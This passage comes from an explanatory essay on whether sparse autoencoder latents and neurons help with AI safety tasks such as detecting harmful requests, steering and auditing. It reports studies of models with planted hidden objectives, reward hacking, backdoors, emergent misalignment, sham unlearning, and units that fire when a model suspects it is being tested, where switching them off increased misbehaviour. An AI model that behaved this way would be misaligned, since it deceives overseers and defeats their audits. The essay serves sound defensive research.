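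The remaining latents may still be meaningful. The latent for errors in code might fail the token test because no set of similar words expresses that concept. Other latents affect which tokens the next attention layer attends to. Liu and Deng picked out latents that seemed to make a token attend to a few specific targets. Ablating them changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as ablating comparable latents. In most layers of the Gemma models, latents that failed the token test were more involved in attention than those that passed. A label such as "legal text" could accurately describe one of these latents but omit its effect on attention. Circuit tracing would also miss this effect, since it treats attention patterns as fixed.

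### Claims that something is absent

The hope of ruling out a hidden objective rested on having a nearly complete list of features. With an incomplete list, finding nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on the coverage. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If it does, the dictionary has a 60% chance of containing a latent that would reveal it, the same as for a London borough. When the auditor finds no such latent, the probability falls to

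0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a search of the dictionary finds no latent for it. If the dictionary had a 95% chance of containing that latent, the probability of the objective would fall to about 0.6%. With a 5% chance, it would fall only to 9.5%. A hidden objective that rarely affects the model's behaviour is probably closer to the 5% case, because the features that dictionaries miss are mostly rare ones. No one can calculate the real figure without knowing how often the objective is active.

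Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poems. In about half of the poems, they found latents for the rhyme word active before the model began the line, which suggests that it plans ahead. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no latent for the planned word.

An auditor can make a stronger claim about a single output, because the graph shows how much of the influence comes from error nodes. If error nodes contribute little and attention patterns don't decide the answer, the absence of a deception latent is reasonable evidence that deception played no part. That absence would have been no evidence for the scrambled malware request, because almost every node on the disguised words was an error node.

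## Whether single-meaning units help in safety work

An auditor can use a few readable units even if the dictionary they come from is incomplete. Researchers have tried using such units to detect harmful text, steer a model's behaviour, and audit a model for problems nobody has described in advance.

A unit can do well on these tasks without having a single meaning. In the invented layer of three neurons, the contract produced the activation vector (3, 4, 0) and the recipe produced (4, −3, 0). A probe trained to flag text about either law or cooking could learn the direction (1.4, 0.2, 0), which gives a reading of 5 on both. This direction would detect such text very well, even though it would have two meanings. We can credit a success to single meaning only if someone relied on a unit's label, for instance to choose the unit or to discard a misleading one.

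### Harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They compared a detector built from a few latents with a baseline linear probe trained on the whole activation vector. They expected the latent-based detector to do better on unfamiliar requests because it would pick up the concept of harmful intent, while the probe would pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

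To make the task hard, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned others into harmless ones by asking, for example, how many words the request contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 more from different collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. A detector using about 20 latents did fit them, but it lost more accuracy on the new prompts than the probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the probe.

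Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original vectors scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new ones. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

SAEs had helped before the test began, though. One of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences. The latent's label was useful here, and it probably helped the linear probe too, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

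### A wider test

One task might have suited SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took the activation vector at the last token of each prompt, converted it to SAE latents, and kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They then compared a classifier trained on these latents with five standard kinds of classifier trained on the original activations.

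With 113 tasks, SAEs were bound to win some by luck. The researchers therefore imagined an engineer who tries every method, keeps the one that scores best on validation examples, and then tests it on fresh ones. Suppose the SAE classifier scores 0.92 in validation and 0.88 on the fresh examples, while the best alternative scores 0.91 and 0.90. The engineer picks the SAE and scores 0.02 lower on the fresh examples than if it had not been an option.

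When training data were plentiful, the engineer would have picked the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, or randomly mislabelled up to half of the examples. SAEs did not improve average performance under any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, such as by being in another language, SAE classifiers often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression.

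The researchers also used the latents' labels to remove some misleading latents, which gave small gains on two tasks. In a task about mentions of living rooms, the eight most useful latents included one described as "mentions of living rooms" and another for materials used in scientific experiments. OpenAI's model o1 ranked the eight by relevance, and keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the altered prompts by 0.024. The same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a second task, but a third task needed all eight latents.

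Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Even the faulty data sets they found with SAEs could be found more simply, by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

### Why a perfect dictionary could still lose

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, doubts that we can learn much about the quality of SAEs from these experiments. He argues that even if a dictionary split the activations perfectly into concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than a linear probe. He thinks the experiments test whether classifiers do better when they depend on fewer concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect this.

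A reader in the same discussion added that the benchmark's concept may differ from the model's. Suppose the benchmark counts every request for lock-picking lessons as harmful, but the model has a feature for wanting to hurt someone. A latent that captures this feature exactly will miss the lock-picking requests and look like a poor detector. The linear probe will do better because it learns the benchmark's concept. Smith and colleagues consider a similar explanation, and also consider that the SAE may lack the right latents or have learned them badly. They suspect several causes.

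This defence supports the theory behind SAEs more than their use in monitoring. A company that wants to block harmful requests has to apply its own definition of harm. If it can write enough examples, a linear probe is the better tool and needs very little compute.

### Detectors chosen by their labels

Training a linear probe requires labelled examples, but a researcher can choose a unit by reading descriptions of what each one responds to. Shone and Dunlap tested this with neurons in open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or text-similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

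This is fairly direct evidence that readable meaning is useful, because the choice depended on the descriptions and readings. If these had been badly wrong, the detectors would have failed. The practical gain is limited for a known danger, since a company can usually write a few hundred examples of it. But it could matter when a new kind of attack appears and nobody has collected examples.

Other detectors work without anyone knowing what their parts mean. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses the activations of "safety neurons" to predict, before a model replies, whether its reply will be harmful. These make up about 5% of all neurons, which would be about 23,000 in a model like Llama 3.1 8B. The detector works even though many of these neurons also matter for helpfulness. Activating the shared neurons in the pattern that serves helpfulness made the model less safe, and activating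 them in the pattern that serves safety made it less helpful.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model exploits loopholes to earn a reward, and uses probes to detect that signal as the model works. The probes could be detecting a single concept or a blend of several. Anthropic found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents helped classifiers detect bioweapons content in a few situations, but that raw activations were a strong and much simpler baseline.

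### Steering and the latents for deception

Single meaning might matter more for steering than for detection. Turning up a unit that represents both honesty and French poetry would have side effects, but a detector can still use such a unit if the mixture rarely causes mistakes.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias, backdoors in code and dangerous or criminal content. Steering with them changed the model's behaviour. For instance, when the researchers turned up a latent for sycophantic praise, the model congratulated a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". Normally it would have pointed out that the phrase already existed.

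Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of these latents, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Steering can show that a latent is able to cause flattery. To find out whether it caused a particular flattering answer, an auditor would have to suppress it on that answer and see whether the flattery went away.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. A judge model gave each answer from 0 to 2 points for containing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the three:

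score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer with 2 points for the concept and 1 for each of the other two criteria scores 3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2. An answer with zero on any of the three scores zero overall, so a method cannot get a high score by making the model just repeat "Golden Gate Bridge".

For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while SAE latents scored under 0.2. The latents also did worse than one of the simplest ways to find a direction, which is to take the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. In a detection test on the same concepts, the latents had an average AUC of about 0.7. This rose to about 0.9 when the researchers used labelled examples to pick each latent instead of relying on its published label. Many of the detection failures therefore came from wrong labels, and the dictionary often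 contained a good latent for the concept. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. Some latents are good at recognising a concept in the input, others at producing it in the output, and few at both. When the researchers discarded latents with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods trained on examples. The finding supports judging what a unit means by its effects as well as its inputs. It also implies that an auditor can't assume the best latent for detecting deception is the right one to suppress.

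### Reading a steering vector with an SAE

Simpler methods often produce better steering directions than SAEs do. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* found that SAEs also give misleading explanations of what those directions contain, for two reasons. Steering vectors differ from the activations on which SAEs are trained, and they can point away from a feature, which a latent cannot express because its activation is never negative.

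The three-neuron layer gives an example. To steer from law towards cooking, subtract the contract's vector from the recipe's:

(4, −3, 0) − (3, 4, 0) = (1, −7, 0)

This vector has a component of 5 along the recipe direction and −5 along the legal direction. An SAE with one latent for each direction would output 5 for recipes and 0 for legal text, so a user who saw only that output would not know that the vector also suppresses legal text. If someone had built the vector to make a model more helpful, the SAE might miss a component that suppresses caution.

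### Steering with neurons

Shone and Dunlap also steered a model with neurons' output vectors, and found that this worked about as well as trained methods. As with detection, they chose the neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. Together with the *AxBench* result, this suggests that a good description of a unit's effects is more useful for steering than a description of the texts that activate it.

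Researchers can produce striking behaviour without labelling units, however. The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) reports pushing each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The pushes were very large, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual-stream vector and shrinking only if the reply was incoherent. The study did not test random directions, so any push of that size might produce a similar number of strange identities. The replies show that forcing a single neuron can have a large effect, but not that each neuron stands for a character.

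### Auditing for a hidden objective

Demand for audits is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to decompose models completely to investigating misbehaviour that is already happening. One reason is that people can now learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good reason to examine activations, but it supports doing so with probes, latents, neurons or natural language autoencoders equally.

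The best-known test of auditing is the game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced a model that secretly exploits the supposed biases of reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams tried to find this objective, knowing only that something was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

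SAEs helped connect odd answers to their source. An auditor could note which latents were active during a suspicious answer, then find the training documents that activated the same latents. Some of those documents described the reward models' biases. The auditor didn't need to suspect these biases beforehand. The method relied on the latents having the same meaning in the answer and in the documents.

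But ordinary semantic search, which finds documents with similar meanings, also worked well for finding the relevant training data. Marks mainly concludes that training data were easier to understand without interpretability tools than he had thought. The teams' success therefore shows that access to a model's internals and data is valuable, but it is weaker evidence that dividing the internals into single-meaning units helps. In later tests with natural language autoencoders, the training data were not available, and SAEs no longer helped reliably.

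### A latent for a bad character

OpenAI used SAEs to investigate emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared latents in GPT-4o before and after such training:

1. Run both versions of the model on the same prompts and convert their activations to latents.
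2. Rank the latents by how much more active they became.
3. Steer with the highest-ranked latents to find out which ones affect misbehaviour.
4. Read the texts on which those latents fire.

The latent with the strongest effect, which the researchers called a "toxic persona" latent, fired on the words of morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also distinguished misaligned models from others.

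The third step would have worked with a latent that nobody could interpret, and a direction found by a simpler comparison of the two models might have had the same effect on behaviour. The latent's meaning helped in the fourth step. The texts suggested that training on bad code had strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned from its earlier training text, which explained why the misbehaviour spread to topics unrelated to code.

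Anthropic has used the same approach before releasing models. *Neurons for Desperation*, a newsletter's account of remarks by an Anthropic researcher, describes units in Claude that respond when a situation looks like a test. When the researchers switched these units off, Claude misbehaved more. As with the direction subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5, switching them off reveals hidden misbehaviour only if the units represent only the suspicion of being tested.

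### Comparing neurons before and after training

Anthropic compares looking for differences between models to checking a new edition of an encyclopedia by reading only the new entries, since any new mistakes must be there. Neurons are convenient for this because a finetuned model has the same neurons as the original. A dictionary trained on the original model may have no latent for something learned during finetuning.

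Shone and Dunlap compared models neuron by neuron in three cases: backdoors, where a trigger sets off hidden behaviour; emergent misalignment; and subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. They found that finetuning reuses functions neurons already had, so a label made for the original model can still be useful afterwards. They also built auditing methods that find the hidden behaviour from the change in weights.

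They then examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Such a model answers fewer test questions correctly, but a lower score doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Based on the neurons, most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Methods whose effect carried over to new material seemed to work like a backdoor. A company that relied on the score could release a model believing the knowledge was gone, when a user might still be able to recover it. Of all these results, this one has the clearest practical use, because a company could use it to decide what to deploy.

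Researchers planted the behaviour in all these models, and planted behaviour can be unusually easy to find. Narrow finetuning often leaves a trace in the raw activations, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. An AI agent can work out from that trace what the training was for, without a dictionary or labelled neurons. A flaw that arises gradually in ordinary training may not leave such an obvious trace.

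### Discovering concepts and acting on them

SAEs seem to do badly at detection and steering but better at auditing. Peng, Movva and colleagues, a group that includes all three people who proposed the atomic theory, offer an explanation in *Position* (2025). In detection and steering, the researcher already has a concept, such as harmful intent, and wants to act on it, whereas in discovery the researcher is looking for concepts. They argue that SAEs are powerful tools for discovery even if other methods are better for acting on known concepts, and suggest using SAEs to find unexpected biases in a model or unknown predictors of health.

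Someone who already has examples of a concept can fit a direction to them, and a general-purpose dictionary is unlikely to contain a better one. A dictionary can be more useful when there are no examples to fit. The DeepMind team's results match this distinction. Its latents were worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent, but the team used them to find the question marks that nobody had thought to look for.

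Readable units are not always poor at acting on known concepts. Neurons chosen by their labels steered about as well as trained methods, and carefully selected latents came close. SAEs have also had successes at discovery, but researchers who looked for alternatives often found good ones. Reading a probe's highest-scoring texts exposed faulty data, semantic search found the relevant training documents, and natural language autoencoders identified a motive for which the SAE had no latent. *Position* is right that failures at detection don't rule out success at discovery, but to show that SAEs are especially good at discovery, researchers have to test them against the best alternatives there too. Dictionaries also tend to miss rare concepts, which could include a hidden objective that seldom becomes active.

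### A known concept without usable examples

Marks thinks the distinction between known and unknown problems leaves out the most valuable cases. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it.

A unit that stands for "what the user believes" could help show whether a model gives the answer it represents as true or the answer it predicts the user believes, provided the unit's label is right. Suppose a company tries to find this out from 1,000 questions, and the users who checked the answers were right about all of them. Both kinds of model would give the same 1,000 answers, so no classifier trained on this data could distinguish them. Questions on which the users are wrong would separate the two, but the company can't label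 those questions if nobody can recognise them.

In a similar experiment in 2024, Marks and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell people's professions from short biographies. Profession and gender always went together in these biographies, so the classifier could use gender as a shortcut. They then read the descriptions of the SAE latents it relied on and removed the latents that concerned gender. The classifier came to depend much more on profession, although the researchers had used no examples that separated the two. The descriptions let them tell gender from profession, which a linear probe could not have learned to do from this data.

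Deleting gendered words from the biographies also turned out to work well, which showed that the task was easier than it had looked. This makes Marks less confident that the method will succeed on harder problems, but he thinks the argument for it still holds. Another participant questioned whether such problems arise in practice, since a company willing to spend heavily on interpretability could put the same effort into creating better data. That is often possible for gender and profession, because someone can look for male nurses and female professors. It is much harder for a model's beliefs about its users, especially once the model's knowledge of a subject exceeds that of the people who would have to label the examples.
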